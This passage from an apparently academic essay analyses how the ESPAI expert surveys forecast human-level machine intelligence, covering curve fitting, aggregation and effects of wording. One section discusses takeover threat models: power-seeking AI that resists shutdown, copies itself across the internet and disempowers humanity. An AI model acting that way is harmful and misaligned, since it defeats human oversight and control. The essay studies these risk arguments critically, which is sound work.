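A curve with two adjustable numbers can pass exactly through two points, but usually not through three. Adamczewski found that badly fitting curves tend to match two of the answers and miss the third. One respondent gave the milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put the chance at 99.98%, which cuts the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in five thousand.

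The squared-error rule is part of the problem because it gives a gap of five percentage points the same weight near 50%, where it is a minor difference of opinion, as near 100%, where it can separate someone with real doubts from someone with none. Adamczewski tried a rule that penalises errors near 0% and 100% more heavily, several other families of curves, and a flexible type of curve that always passes through all three points. None of these changed the combined forecast much. Most of the original fits were acceptable, so the bad ones had little influence, although he says he doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small.

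Another limitation, which Zhang and colleagues point out, is that the gamma curve always approaches 100% eventually, so it cannot represent the view that the milestone may never be reached. Some respondents did answer "never". In 2022 the organisers replaced this answer with the largest number that any other respondent gave, and in 2023 they replaced it with 100,000,000 years.

Replacing "never" with a date in the very distant future does little harm, because the resulting curve is at zero in every year that matters here. The organisers report that the exact number made no difference. Respondents who answered "never" still count in the average. If one respondent in ten gave that answer for all three probabilities, the combined curve could not rise above 90% for millions of years, and it would cross 50% only when the other nine gave the milestone an average chance of about 56%. Leaving such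 answers out, as Müller and Bostrom did, makes the averages earlier.

### Averaging the curves

To combine the curves, the ESPAI organisers take each future year in turn and average all the respondents' probabilities for that year. With n respondents, the aggregate forecast is

A(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

and the headline date is the year in which A(t) reaches 50%.

Averaging the years instead would not have been sensible, because a few extreme answers can dominate the mean. In the 2023 survey, the median respondent to the fixed-probabilities wording said full automation would be 50% likely in 70 years, but the mean in Adamczewski's table is about 784,000 years. Roughly 390 people received that version of the question, so three answers of "never", counted as 100 million years each, are enough to produce a mean that large.

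A small invented example shows what averaging probabilities does. Anna expects the milestone soon and Ben expects it late in the century.

| Probability that the milestone is reached by | 2040 | 2050 | 2060 | 2070 | 2080 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 70% | 90% | 96% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Ben | 2% | 10% | 20% | 36% | 50% | 86% |
| Mean of Anna and Ben | 36% | 50% | 58% | 67% | 75% | 93% |
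| Chloe | 0% | 5% | 10% | 16% | 30% | 45% |
| Mean of all three | 24% | 35% | 42% | 50% | 60% | 77% |
| Median of all three | 2% | 10% | 20% | 36% | 50% | 86% |

The mean of Anna's and Ben's curves crosses 50% in 2050, although Anna gives that year 90% and Ben gives it 10%. With only two people, the median for each year is the midpoint of their probabilities, so it gives the same curve as the mean. The two methods give different dates when a third person, Chloe, joins with an even later forecast than Ben's. The mean now reaches 50% in 2070. The median reaches 50% in 2080, because Ben's probability is the middle one of the three in every year.

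The two curves also differ in shape, because the median starts lower, ends higher, and puts more of the probability in the years between. In 2040 the mean is 24%, almost entirely because of Anna, while the median is 2%. By 2100 Chloe's doubts lower the mean to 77%, while the median is 86%. Adamczewski found the same pattern in the real data for both milestones and for all four of the individual occupations in the survey.

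The real curves happen to cross near the middle, so for HLMI and full automation taken separately, his median method gives 50% dates very close to the published ones. Zhang and colleagues instead used the median k and the median θ across all respondents, which moved ESPAI's 2016 date for HLMI only from 2061 to 2058. The choice between mean and median matters much more for low and high probabilities. The claim that researchers see a real chance of HLMI by the early 2030s relies on the mean, and so on a minority who expect it soon.

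Neither method is clearly right. Zhang and colleagues chose theirs partly because earlier research suggested it makes forecasts more accurate. Adamczewski prefers the median mainly for convenience and says he has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement.

He also considers the geometric mean of odds, which has better theoretical support. It is much more sensitive than the ordinary mean to differences between very small probabilities. If one person says 10% and another says 1%, the ordinary mean is 5.5%, and if the second person says 0.1% instead, it is still 5.05%. The geometric mean of odds falls from about 3.2% to 1.0%. Whether that is desirable depends on whether someone who answers 0.1% has good reason to be so sure. The method doesn't work for ESPAI, because so many of the fitted curves are at practically 0% or 100% in any given year.

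### Pooling tasks and occupations

To get the single estimate that he recommends, Adamczewski puts the answers about tasks and occupations in one pool, gives the two questions equal weight, and takes the median. The result is quite different from either of the published curves, shown here as he recomputed them:

| Forecast from the 2023 round | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
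| HLMI, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His recomputation puts the 50% date for full automation at 2110, six years before the published 2116.)

The pooled 50% date lies between the other two, but the pooled 80% date is earlier than on either published curve. This is because the median gives so little weight to the people whose low probabilities lower those curves in later years. Pooling and switching to the median are separate decisions, and someone could accept pooling without accepting the median.

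The case for pooling is that the two milestones should fall close together, so dates 69 years apart can't both be good estimates. But if respondents had two different events in mind, the pooled curve forecasts neither one. Adamczewski himself has only moderate confidence in pooling.

For a deadline of 2100, like Dung's, the pooled forecast gives a probability of a little under 80%, and the curve for full automation alone gives a little under 50%. For 2050, the pooled forecast gives slightly more than 20%, while the HLMI curve gives more than 50%. The same survey can therefore make arrival by mid-century look likely or unlikely, depending on which curve is used. Adamczewski recommends always quoting two points on the curve, such as 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103, rather than a single year.

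### How much the respondents disagree

The published graph of the 2023 HLMI forecast shows the combined curve inside a narrow shaded band labeled "95% Confidence Interval". A reader could easily take this to mean that 95% of the experts gave answers within the band, or at least that they mostly agreed.

The band shows how much the average might have changed if the survey had happened to reach a different set of similar people. To draw it, the organisers use a method called bootstrapping. They draw a new list of the same length at random from the list of respondents, so that some people appear more than once and others not at all, and compute the combined curve again. In 2016 they repeated this 10,000 times. The band contains the middle 95% of the resulting curves.

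An average can be precise even when respondents disagree completely. If half of the 1,714 respondents to the HLMI question had given a certain year a probability of 0% and the other half 100%, the average would be 50%, with a 95% band extending only about 2.4 percentage points on either side. Grace and colleagues explain below the graph that the band is thinner for 2023 than for 2022 because the sample was larger, not because the respondents' predictions had converged.

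Adamczewski replaces the band with the range that contains the middle half of respondents' individual curves. In the pooled data, this range puts the chance that machines will be able to do all human work at 1% to 60% by 2048 and 25% to 100% by 2103. A quarter of respondents therefore thought it almost impossible by 2048, and another quarter thought it more likely than not. He shows only the middle half because a band containing 95% of the curves would cover almost the entire graph. Some of this spread comes from differences in wording rather than between people, because the pool combines answers to all versions of the question.

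Answers still vary widely among people who received the same wording. Among those who gave the number of years until a 50% chance of HLMI, the middle 70% of answers ranged from 7 to 50 years. For full automation, the range was 20 to 200 years. Many of the curves for full automation are close to zero in 2080 and 2100, many are close to 100%, and relatively few are in between. An average of around 50% for those years therefore matches very few people's views.

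In the 2016 survey, neither seniority nor number of citations predicted when a respondent expected HLMI, so the disagreement isn't simply between leading researchers and beginners. Where respondents had studied was a better predictor. The combined forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 30 years among those with an undergraduate degree from Asia, compared with 74 years among those with one from North America. In 2023, respondents who had studied in Asia still expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than the others.

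Many respondents seem unaware of how much their forecasts differ. When the organisers asked them in 2023 how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, 44% answered "not much" and only 10% answered "a lot".

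## Whether the surveys ask about the AI that the risk arguments describe

ESPAI's organisers asked about machines that outperform human workers, while Dung and Carlsmith argue about machines that could take control from humanity. A reader who accepts every number in the survey still needs S1, the claim that machines able to outperform human workers could also take control from humanity or would lead to machines that could.

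### The systems that the arguments need

Dung distinguishes three kinds of AI by how far they surpass humans. Powerful AI has the cognitive abilities to outperform humans in some domains that confer significant power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) surpasses humans in all or virtually all cognitive abilities, including memory, planning and social understanding. Superintelligence vastly surpasses humans in all or virtually all of these abilities, by a margin Dung compares to that of humans over dogs. Every superintelligence is therefore an AGI, and every AGI is a powerful AI.

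Dung thinks that many kinds of powerful AI could disempower humanity, so the first premise could come true well before anyone can build AGI.

Carlsmith defines the AI he is concerned with, which he calls an APS system (advanced, planning, strategically aware), partly by how it works. It must outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power. It must also do agentic planning, which means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, based on a model of the world. Finally, it must have strategic awareness, which means that its model represents reasonably well what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people. Such a system could predict, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it tried to stop humans from turning it off, and it would use that prediction in its plans.

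AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, counts as a planner on this definition but lacks strategic awareness, because its model covers only the board. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request isn't even a planner, unless it chose those words to further some objective.

Neither Dung nor Carlsmith includes bad intentions in these definitions. An appendix to *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* compares Carlsmith's argument with the paper's own claims, and it also treats misalignment and power-seeking as separate from the systems' abilities. A survey question can therefore support an arrival premise without mentioning hostile AI, but it must cover planning and strategic awareness to support Carlsmith's version.

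| Event | What machines must do better than people | Must they do physical work? | Must they be cheaper than people? | Must they plan in pursuit of objectives? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI (Dung) | Some domains that confer power | No | No | No |
| AGI (Dung) | Virtually all cognitive abilities | No | No | They must be able to plan |
| Superintelligence (Dung) | The same, by a vast margin | No | No | They must be able to plan |
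| APS system (Carlsmith) | Some tasks that confer power | No | No, but building them must be affordable | Yes |
| HLMI (ESPAI) | Every task | Yes | Yes | Only if some task calls for it |
| FAOL (ESPAI) | Every occupation | Yes | Yes | Only if some occupation calls for it |

### Where the survey milestones demand too much

Suppose that a system is better than any human at hacking and scientific research but cannot wire a house. It could be a powerful AI in Dung's sense, and with the right kind of planning it would be one of Carlsmith's systems, but it would not be HLMI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, calls HLMI "a very high bar" because it covers all tasks, not only intellectual ones. HLMI must also be cheaper than human workers. A government might pay more for a superhuman hacker than for its human ones, and the system would be just as dangerous at that price.

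A reader commenting on AI Impacts' announcement of the 2023 results objected that AI could kill everyone before anybody observed HLMI or full automation of labor, and that predicting those milestones therefore doesn't help much in predicting when AI becomes dangerous.

This mismatch makes the survey a poor guide to the exact date, but it doesn't harm the argument from surveys. If HLMI brings dangerous AI with it, then for any year t

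P(dangerous AI is feasible by t) ≥ P(HLMI is feasible by t)

and a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 means at least a 50% chance of dangerous AI by 2047. An arrival premise needs just such a lower limit.

How far the true probability exceeds the limit depends on the order in which machines master different tasks. The 2023 respondents gave dates for 39 individual tasks. Grace and colleagues report a 50% chance that within ten years AI could find and patch a security flaw in a widely used open-source project without human help. The chance reached 50% in 2040 for wiring a new house, 2042 for researching and writing a high-quality machine learning paper, and 2045 for proving theorems that top mathematics journals would publish. So the respondents expected some hacking skill to come early, but they did not expect manual work to lag behind research. If it does lag, dangerous AI could precede HLMI by much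 longer than their answers suggest.

The task dates also cast doubt on how literally respondents took the words "every task". Machines can't do every task before they can do each one, so the 50% date for HLMI should be no earlier than the date for any single task. Yet the HLMI date of 2047 is only two years after the date for publishable theorems, and three years before the date for solving a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The HLMI date could still precede the date for long-standing problems without strict contradiction, because machines could surpass human mathematicians and still fail at problems that neither had solved. Different random groups of respondents also answered the different questions. Even so, two years is little time for machines to become capable of all the tasks the survey didn't list.

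Grace and colleagues suggest, from testing the questions, that people may think of physical manipulation when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks. If so, many HLMI answers are about something like Dung's AGI, which involves only cognitive abilities. The answers would then match the AI in the philosophical arguments more closely than the definitions imply, but the survey date would be a less cautious estimate of when such AI will arrive than it looks.

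### Where they demand too little

The lower limit holds only if HLMI brings dangerous AI with it, but the definition of HLMI doesn't mention objectives. A hypothetical economy might run on many separate tools that together cover every task. One tool translates, another classifies proteins, another installs wiring, and none pursues anything beyond its own task. This economy would have HLMI but might have no APS systems.

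Carlsmith thinks APS systems might turn out not to be a very important kind of AI. He notes that many tasks don't seem to need planning or strategic awareness, that specialised systems may need less of both, and that developers might choose other designs because of the danger. He also gives reasons to expect the opposite, chiefly that planning and strategic awareness are useful for many of the things people want AI to do.

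To count as HLMI, a collection of tools would have to run a company and direct a military campaign unaided, since both are tasks. If a human manager carries the output of one tool to the next, the machines are not unaided. If the tools pass their results among themselves, the collection as a whole is making and carrying out plans. Carlsmith's definition allows a planner to consist of many interacting parts that are not planners themselves, and it includes systems that plan only after someone gives them a task. Taken literally, HLMI probably does imply that APS systems are feasible, though they might be rare.

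Full automation of labor more clearly implies AI that can pursue long-term aims than a milestone defined by tasks does. A task can be small enough for a simple tool, whereas a chief executive's job involves pursuing aims for years as circumstances change. Full automation of labor therefore fits Carlsmith's systems better, but survey respondents expect it much later.

The gap between outperforming workers and defeating humanity is wider. The HLMI definition compares machines with "human workers" without specifying how skilled those workers are or by how much machines must outperform them. A machine slightly better and slightly cheaper than an ordinary worker at everything would arguably qualify. To disempower humanity, it would have to overcome billions of people who control the power stations and the armies. Carlsmith expects APS systems to arrive alongside many other kinds of AI, so those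 people would also have AI of their own, some of which may help contain the APS systems.

Dung replies that a task-by-task comparison leaves out the advantages of being software, such as speed and ease of copying. Dung also argues that powerful AI might help design its successors, and that people might hand it control of important infrastructure for efficiency. Once connected to the internet, it could spread copies of itself, and then nobody could simply turn it off. These are fair reasons to think that HLMI would be dangerous, but the survey dates provide no evidence for them.

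How much this matters depends on whether an argument's premise about the arrival of AI already includes the AI winning a struggle for control. Carlsmith leaves that outcome to a later premise, that some AI systems' power-seeking will grow until it disempowers humanity. He deliberately sets a low threshold for arrival, which includes some systems that may not be very threatening even in combination, and he doubts that any threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger. HLMI is enough for an arrival premise like his. Dung's first premise requires more, because Dung counts an AI as capable of disempowering humanity only if it would succeed if it tried. A survey about HLMI therefore supports Dung's premise only with a further argument that HLMI would win.

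### What respondents expected after HLMI

Two follow-up questions narrow these gaps a little. In one, the organisers told respondents to assume that HLMI will exist and asked how soon afterwards there would be machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions". The median answers in 2023 were a 10% chance within two years and a 60% chance within thirty, similar to the 2016 medians of 10% and 50%.

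Combining the 60% with the 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 gives a chance of about 30% that vastly superhuman AI exists by 2077. As with the similar calculation for Bostrom's survey, this treats the answers to two questions as one person's beliefs. It also relies on a broad definition, since the full wording in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defines "vastly better" as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper". A machine surgeon no more skilled than a human one would meet that standard if it cost a thousandth as much. Machines that are only vastly cheaper could be dangerous in large numbers, but they are not superintelligent in Dung's sense, so the 60% may overstate how likely respondents thought superintelligence was.

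Mowshowitz objects from the other side that the two-year figure of 10% makes no sense. In his view, a machine that works quite differently from a human brain and still does everything better would be vastly better from the start. This is partly persuasive, because machines will pass humans at different tasks in different years, and by the time they pass them at the last one they will probably be far ahead at most of the others. But respondents had to consider all professions, including the last, in which the machines' lead would still be small, so a low two-year figure is defensible. It is also compatible with machines being far ahead in research and strategy, the domains that matter for disempowerment, on the day HLMI arrives.

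For the other question, the organisers listed eleven traits, and between 649 and 667 people judged the chance that some of the leading AI systems of 2043 would show each one. Grace and colleagues report that 82% thought it likely or very likely that some would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. The lowest-rated trait was "take actions to attain power", the only one with a median answer below "even chance". The organisers point out that this trait is central to Carlsmith's argument.

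That answer doesn't count against Carlsmith's and Dung's arrival premise, because a system that could take power but doesn't try to would still satisfy it. The answer does bear on their later premises about what AI will do, but it is weak evidence. The combined forecast gives HLMI a less than 50% chance of arriving by 2043, and someone who expects no very capable AI by then has little reason to expect power-seeking AI. The answer would be more informative if respondents had been told to assume that HLMI exists, as in the question about superhuman machines. The high rating for unexpected ways of achieving goals also doesn't show that respondents expected strategic awareness, because a program that only plays Go can surprise its opponents.

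### Feasibility and disruption

The instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption" doesn't settle what counts as feasible. For the single tasks, the organisers defined "feasible" to mean that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. They gave no such definition for the HLMI question, so respondents had to decide for themselves how much further work a "feasible" machine might still need.

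Dung's notion of feasibility is looser in one respect, because it depends on how hard humanity tries. Someone who expects governments to restrict AI research for decades might give HLMI a late date and still agree with Dung that humanity could build it sooner with enough effort. In this respect too, the survey dates are conservative estimates of feasibility in Dung's sense.

The survey's HLMI forecasts are not cautious estimates for the stronger premise that someone will build the AI. Nobody can build a machine before it is feasible, so the chance that HLMI is feasible by 2047 is an upper limit on the chance that anyone has built it by then. Dangerous AI that falls short of HLMI could come earlier, and HLMI itself could be built later than the survey's forecast date for feasibility, or never. Without evidence about incentives and regulation, the survey therefore gives neither an upper nor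 a lower limit for a premise about what people will actually build.

The HLMI forecast is conditional on science continuing without major disruption. If there is a 20% chance of a war or other catastrophe that prevents HLMI before 2047, the 50% falls to 0.8 × 50% = 40%. A reader who accepts Dung's offer to treat the whole argument as conditional on no such catastrophe can use the 50% unchanged, but the conclusion then has the same condition. Carlsmith's 65% has no explicit condition, so the HLMI figure needs a discount before the two are compared. The wording also leaves it unclear whether a treaty that halted AI research would count as a disruption.

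The HLMI forecast excludes futures in which human science stops. These include futures in which an AI that falls short of HLMI kills everyone, as the reader of AI Impacts' announcement feared. Dangerous AI has already arrived in those futures, so the discount should cover only disruptions with other causes.

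## How the wording of the question moves the date

ESPAI's organisers assigned the wordings at random, so the groups that received different wordings should hold much the same views, and a large difference between their answers almost certainly comes from the wording. Comparing the groups therefore tests S2, the premise that the answers report a stable opinion. Asking for probabilities instead of years moved the date by a decade or more, and so did asking about occupations instead of tasks.

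### Asking for years or for probabilities

A researcher who thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years should answer "20 years" to the fixed-probabilities wording and "50%" to the fixed-years wording. Both answers describe the same point on the researcher's probability curve, so the wording shouldn't affect the forecast.

The question's wording affected the forecast in 2023. In the raw answers that Adamczewski tabulates, the median respondent to the fixed-probabilities wording thought HLMI would be 50% likely in 20 years. With the fixed-years wording, the median chance was only 30% within 20 years and didn't reach 50% until 40 years. After fitting and averaging the curves, Grace and colleagues found that the chance reached 50% in 17 years (2040) with the fixed-probabilities wording and in 34 years (2057) with the fixed-years wording. They don't know which wording is more accurate,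 so they give both equal weight, and the headline date of 2047 falls in between.

The combined HLMI date moved 13 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The two wordings in the 2023 round produced dates 17 years apart, a larger difference than the change between rounds.

The wording also affects forecasts of milestones that are easier to picture than HLMI, such as machines being able to fully take over the job of a retail salesperson. With the fixed-years wording, the median answer was a 50% chance by 2043. Adamczewski found that 2043 was at the 85th percentile among people who had to supply the year themselves, which made it an unusually late forecast in that group. Fixed-years answers implied later dates in all three rounds with published results.

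One possible cause is that the fixed-probabilities question is worded as if the milestone will become 90% likely at some point, and respondents only have to say when. Someone with doubts can write "never", but the wording doesn't encourage that answer. The same person can easily answer a fixed-years question with three low probabilities. If so, the fixed-probabilities wording makes respondents look more confident than they are. The choice of years may also matter, since a list of 10, 20 and 40 years could lead respondents to think that most of the uncertainty lies beyond the first decade.

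Comparisons over time suffer less from this problem, because a bias of the same size in every round cancels out. Grace and colleagues compared the 2022 and 2023 answers to the fixed-probabilities wording alone, excluding the most extreme answers. The time until a 50% chance of HLMI had shortened by about 12 years, and the time until a 50% chance of full automation of labor by about 38 years. Neither change is likely to be random variation. The survey is therefore better evidence of a shift toward earlier forecasts than of any particular date.

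### Asking about tasks or about occupations

Replacing "every task" with "all occupations" has a much larger effect. With the fixed-probabilities wording, the median respondent gave full automation of labor a 50% chance of arriving within 70 years, compared with 20 years for HLMI. The table combines both changes of wording.

| Wording in the 2023 round | Median probability within 20 years | Median probability within 50 years |
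|---|---|---|
| HLMI, fixed probabilities | 50% | 90% |
| HLMI, fixed years | 30% | at least 50% |
| FAOL, fixed probabilities | at most 10% | between 10% and 50% |
| FAOL, fixed years | 2% | 10% |

Some entries are ranges because the organisers didn't ask about that exact point. For example, the median respondent to the fixed-probabilities wording thought full automation was 10% likely within 40 years and 50% likely within 70, so the probability at 50 years must be between 10% and 50%.

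Random samples of the same 2,778 researchers answered differently worded questions about how likely machines were to surpass human workers by 2073, 50 years after the survey. The median answer was 90% for one wording and 10% for the other. A reader who saw only one of these figures would conclude either that researchers were nearly sure this would happen or that they thought it unlikely.

This is a problem for S2 because jobs consist of tasks, so the dates should be close, and full automation should come first if there is any gap. HLMI implies full automation, because once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, no job remains that people do better. Full automation doesn't imply HLMI, since some tasks are nobody's job. The wording also suggests that full automation should come first, because HLMI requires that machines "can accomplish" every task, while full automation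 requires only that machines "could be built" to do every job.

For any year t, then, a consistent forecaster should give

P(FAOL by t) ≥ P(HLMI by t)

The survey's combined forecasts violate this rule by more than sixty years in all three rounds.

### Explanations for the gap

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for the difference, but they list several possible explanations. One is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue undisrupted. Researchers who expected a war or an economic collapse would have had to set that expectation aside when forecasting HLMI but not when forecasting full automation.

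A rough calculation shows how much disruption they would have had to expect. If HLMI implies full automation, then

P(FAOL by t) ≥ P(no disruption by t) × P(HLMI by t, given no disruption)

With the fixed-years wording, the median probabilities within 20 years are 2% for full automation and 30% for HLMI. For the clause about disruption to explain this whole gap, the chance of no disruption could be at most 2/30, or about 7%, so respondents would have had to think a major disruption of science at least 93% likely by 2043. This calculation treats the medians of two groups as one person's beliefs, but the result is so extreme that the clause can explain only a small part of the gap.

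Another possible explanation is the order of the questions. Before forecasting full automation, respondents gave dates for four occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then named an existing occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable and gave a date for it. Anyone who has just given a date for one of the hardest jobs to automate is likely to put full automation at least that late. Respondents to the HLMI question didn't answer these questions first, so they may have pictured typical tasks and forgotten the hardest ones.

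If question order explains the gap, the later date may be the more carefully considered one, because full automation depends on automating the last job. Or the exercise may have focused respondents on a job that seemed impossible to automate only because they had thought about it for just a few seconds. A future survey could measure the effect of question order by asking some people about full automation without the earlier questions.

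Grace and colleagues suggested in their 2024 preprint that only the word "occupations" makes people think of physical work, but they left this out of the published paper. The occupations respondents expected to be automated last give the suggestion little support. The most common category was computer and mathematical jobs, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77, healthcare with 56, management with 49 and the arts with 39. Surgery and nursing involve manual skill, but if respondents had seen physical work as the main obstacle, plumbers and builders would probably be near the top of the list.

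The preprint also suggests that respondents took "full automation" to mean that employers had replaced their workers, despite being told to consider feasibility, not adoption. This is plausible, since "automation" ordinarily means something that has happened to a workplace. If so, the 2116 date is for a different event from the one in Dung's first premise, which concerns only what humanity could build.

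Mowshowitz, who thinks the contrast between the two dates makes no sense, suggests that respondents may also have understood a "task" as something small and self-contained. A job includes deciding which tasks to do, noticing when a plan has failed and keeping a project going for years. The definition of HLMI covers these activities, but respondents may not have thought of them when they read "every task". Reading "task" narrowly would also weaken the case that HLMI brings dangerous AI, because a collection of separate tools could then qualify as HLMI.

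The economist Jakub Growiec thinks the answers about full automation are the less reliable ones. He argues that automating everything includes management and political decisions, which amounts to AI taking over, and that some respondents may choose very distant dates because they resist admitting this possibility. But his argument applies to "every task" as well as to "all occupations". It explains the gap only if respondents think of managers and politicians when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". He has no direct evidence of what they were thinking.

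The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel considered a milestone defined by both occupations and tasks. Its median date, assuming arrival before 2100, was 2050, which is far closer to the HLMI date than to 2116. Perhaps people give earlier dates for jobs once they think of them as lists of tasks. But the panel also answered two and a half years later, was a more mixed group, and could ignore physical work and the hardest tenth of each job. Any of these differences could explain the earlier date.

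### HLMI before the jobs it includes

The date for HLMI should also be no earlier than the date for automating any single job, as with tasks. Yet a chart in the published paper, which sorts the milestones by the year in which they become 50% likely, places the jobs of surgeon and AI researcher even later than solving a long-standing problem in mathematics. Their dates are therefore after 2050, compared with 2047 for HLMI.

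Machines that failed at the mathematics problem might still count as HLMI, because humans had failed at it too. But people perform surgery and do AI research every day, so machines that couldn't do these two jobs better and more cheaply would not be HLMI.

Probabilities for a single year show the same conflict. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by a careers advice organisation, reports that the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033. The median answer to the fixed-years wording was a 10% chance of HLMI by the same year, even though HLMI would require machines to be able to do every job, including that one.

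Averaging can't have created the inconsistency. If each respondent's probability for HLMI were no higher than their probability for surgery, the average and median for HLMI would be no higher either. Chance and imperfect curve fitting may account for a difference of a few years, and the no-disruption clause for a little more. Any larger difference means that some respondents would have contradicted themselves if they had answered both questions.

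The test also helps to choose between the explanations for the gap. Respondents gave dates for automating the work of surgeons and AI researchers before they had to name one of the last jobs to be automated, so naming that job can't have made those two dates later. It may have made the date for full automation later still, but the effect already appears when respondents are asked about single, familiar jobs.

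AI research offers the closest comparison between a task and a job. Respondents expected AI to write a publishable machine learning paper by 2042, but to do an AI researcher's whole job only after 2050. The gap is reasonable because the task description supplies the research question, which a researcher would have to find. This supports the idea that people think of tasks as parts of a job, leaving out the hard work of connecting them. But it doesn't make the HLMI date consistent, because HLMI covers every task, including finding a good research question.

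### An experiment with a much larger effect

Grace and colleagues mention a more extreme effect of wording, from a 2023 study in which Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates to estimate the risk of human extinction. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), the median answer was 5% when people gave the chance of extinction by 2100 as a percentage. Others first saw the probabilities of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was roughly 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower.

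The result applies only partly to ESPAI's dates. The participants were not AI researchers, and Grace and colleagues think technical knowledge and training in mathematics may make experts less susceptible. The participants also estimated the probability of a risk, not a date. A percentage scale leaves little room for very small risks because people tend to answer in whole numbers, and even 1% is 150,000 times larger than 1 in 15 million. The forecasts that matter for the premise that advanced AI will arrive within decades are mostly between 10% and 90%, where a change of wording could alter a probability by at most a factor of nine. Dates have no such limit, so a change of wording can move them by centuries.

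The study also changed both the examples and the answer format, so the size of the gap doesn't show which change mattered. In the FAQ on ESPAI's methods, AI Impacts replies that researchers have observed this effect only once, as far as Grace knows, and that even if it is real, the lower answers may not be more reliable. Grace adds that ESPAI respondents who had thought a lot about the effects of very advanced AI gave similar or somewhat higher estimates of the risk than those who had thought little. This is a fair defence of the risk estimates, but it doesn't help the dates, which changed with the wording in ESPAI itself.

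Nobody could have detected the effect from one version of the question. The 5% looks like an ordinary survey result until one sees the other number, and the 2047 date would have looked just as ordinary if the organisers had asked only about HLMI.

### The organisers' reply

ESPAI's organisers ask about the same topic in several ways to find out whether unimportant choices of wording affect the answers. When earlier rounds showed that they did, the organisers kept all the versions and reported the differences. A survey with a single wording would look more consistent only because it couldn't reveal such differences, so it would be unfair to trust ESPAI less because its organisers checked.

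The reply gives more reason to trust the organisers' honesty than to trust the dates. Combining the answers to two wordings gives a more accurate forecast if one set is too early and the other too late by similar amounts. If both are wrong in the same direction, or if one is right, the combined forecast is less accurate than the better of the two. Grace herself lists the inconsistency of experts' predictions across wordings among the survey's most serious limitations.

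Answers to the questions about human extinction agree more across wordings than the dates do. Each 2023 respondent received one of three versions, and AI Impacts' results page reports medians of 5%, 10% and 5%. Oddly, the 10% is for extinction or similar disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control AI, while the broader question, which covered every way AI advances could have that result, had a median of 5%. Perhaps respondents found the danger more believable when the question described how it would happen. Still, all three medians are at least 5%, so a philosopher who cites the survey to show that worry about AI isn't fringe can rely on that figure whichever version one prefers.

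### What opinion lies behind the answers

Premise S2 fails by the standard set out for it. Asking researchers for probabilities instead of years should make no difference, but it moves the date for HLMI by 17 years. There are three ways to interpret this effect, and how much it weakens the argument from surveys depends on which is correct.

The most sceptical explanation for the effect of wording is that most respondents had no opinion about the date until the organisers asked for one. Adamczewski notes that "purists" might call expert opinion on the subject "undefined or unstable". The explanation is believable because respondents had to give numbers for several milestones and answer many other questions, all in a median of 16 minutes by the organisers' estimate. People who invent an answer on the spot rely on whatever the question brings to mind, which would explain why small changes in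 wording have such large effects.

The predicted dates became much earlier between 2022 and 2023 even though the wording stayed the same, which suggests that respondents' answers reflected some opinion. They were evidently reacting to something outside the questionnaire. They may have judged the new language models carefully or just been caught up in the excitement around them, so the shift doesn't prove that their views were well founded.

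A more moderate interpretation is that researchers have a vague opinion and each wording brings out a different part of it. Someone may believe both that AI is advancing very fast and that some human work will take a long time to automate. A question about tasks brings the first belief to mind, and a question about jobs brings up the second. On this reading, the different answers mark out a range, and it makes sense to pool them, as Adamczewski does. He argues that anyone who refuses to pool tasks and occupations because the answers differ should also refuse to pool the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which the organisers have always pooled. But the cases aren't quite parallel, because years and probabilities are two ways of describing one forecast, whereas tasks and occupations may have made respondents think of two different events.

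This interpretation fits the evidence best, but it leaves a very wide range, from 10% to 90% for 2073. Claims that hold at both ends, such as that the median researcher saw at least a 10% chance by then, don't depend on the wording, but claims that require a probability above 50% do. Researchers' considered opinion could also lie outside this range, because the organisers tried only four combinations of wording and another might have produced a higher or lower number.

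The remaining possibility is that one wording is better and the others should be ignored. Someone could prefer the HLMI question because it is about what machines can do and is less likely to make people think of employers and layoffs, or the full automation question because respondents had to consider actual jobs before answering it. The conflict between the forecasts for HLMI and the surgeon's job doesn't show which wording is better, because it could be resolved either by moving the HLMI date later or by moving the surgeon date earlier.

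A better way to choose between asking for years and asking for probabilities is to compare the two sets of forecasts on tasks that AI has since mastered. The organisers could do this because they used both wordings for all 39 individual tasks. Even if one wording proved clearly more accurate, it might not be better for a milestone as distant as HLMI, but readers would have a reason to prefer its answers that doesn't depend on which date they like.

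Authors who quote only the 2047 date in effect treat the HLMI question as the better one, usually without saying why. AI Impacts, which organises the surveys, has been more careful. When it published its first results from the 2022 round, it hadn't yet analysed the answers about full automation, and it warned that a date based on HLMI alone was "expected to be low relative to an overall estimate".

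## Who answered and who did not

ESPAI's organisers assign question wordings at random, which lets them compare groups of respondents. They learn nothing from this about the researchers who didn't respond, who made up 85% of those they reached in 2023. S3, the premise that the respondents represent everyone invited, holds only if the nonrespondents would have given similar answers.

### How the organisers recruited respondents

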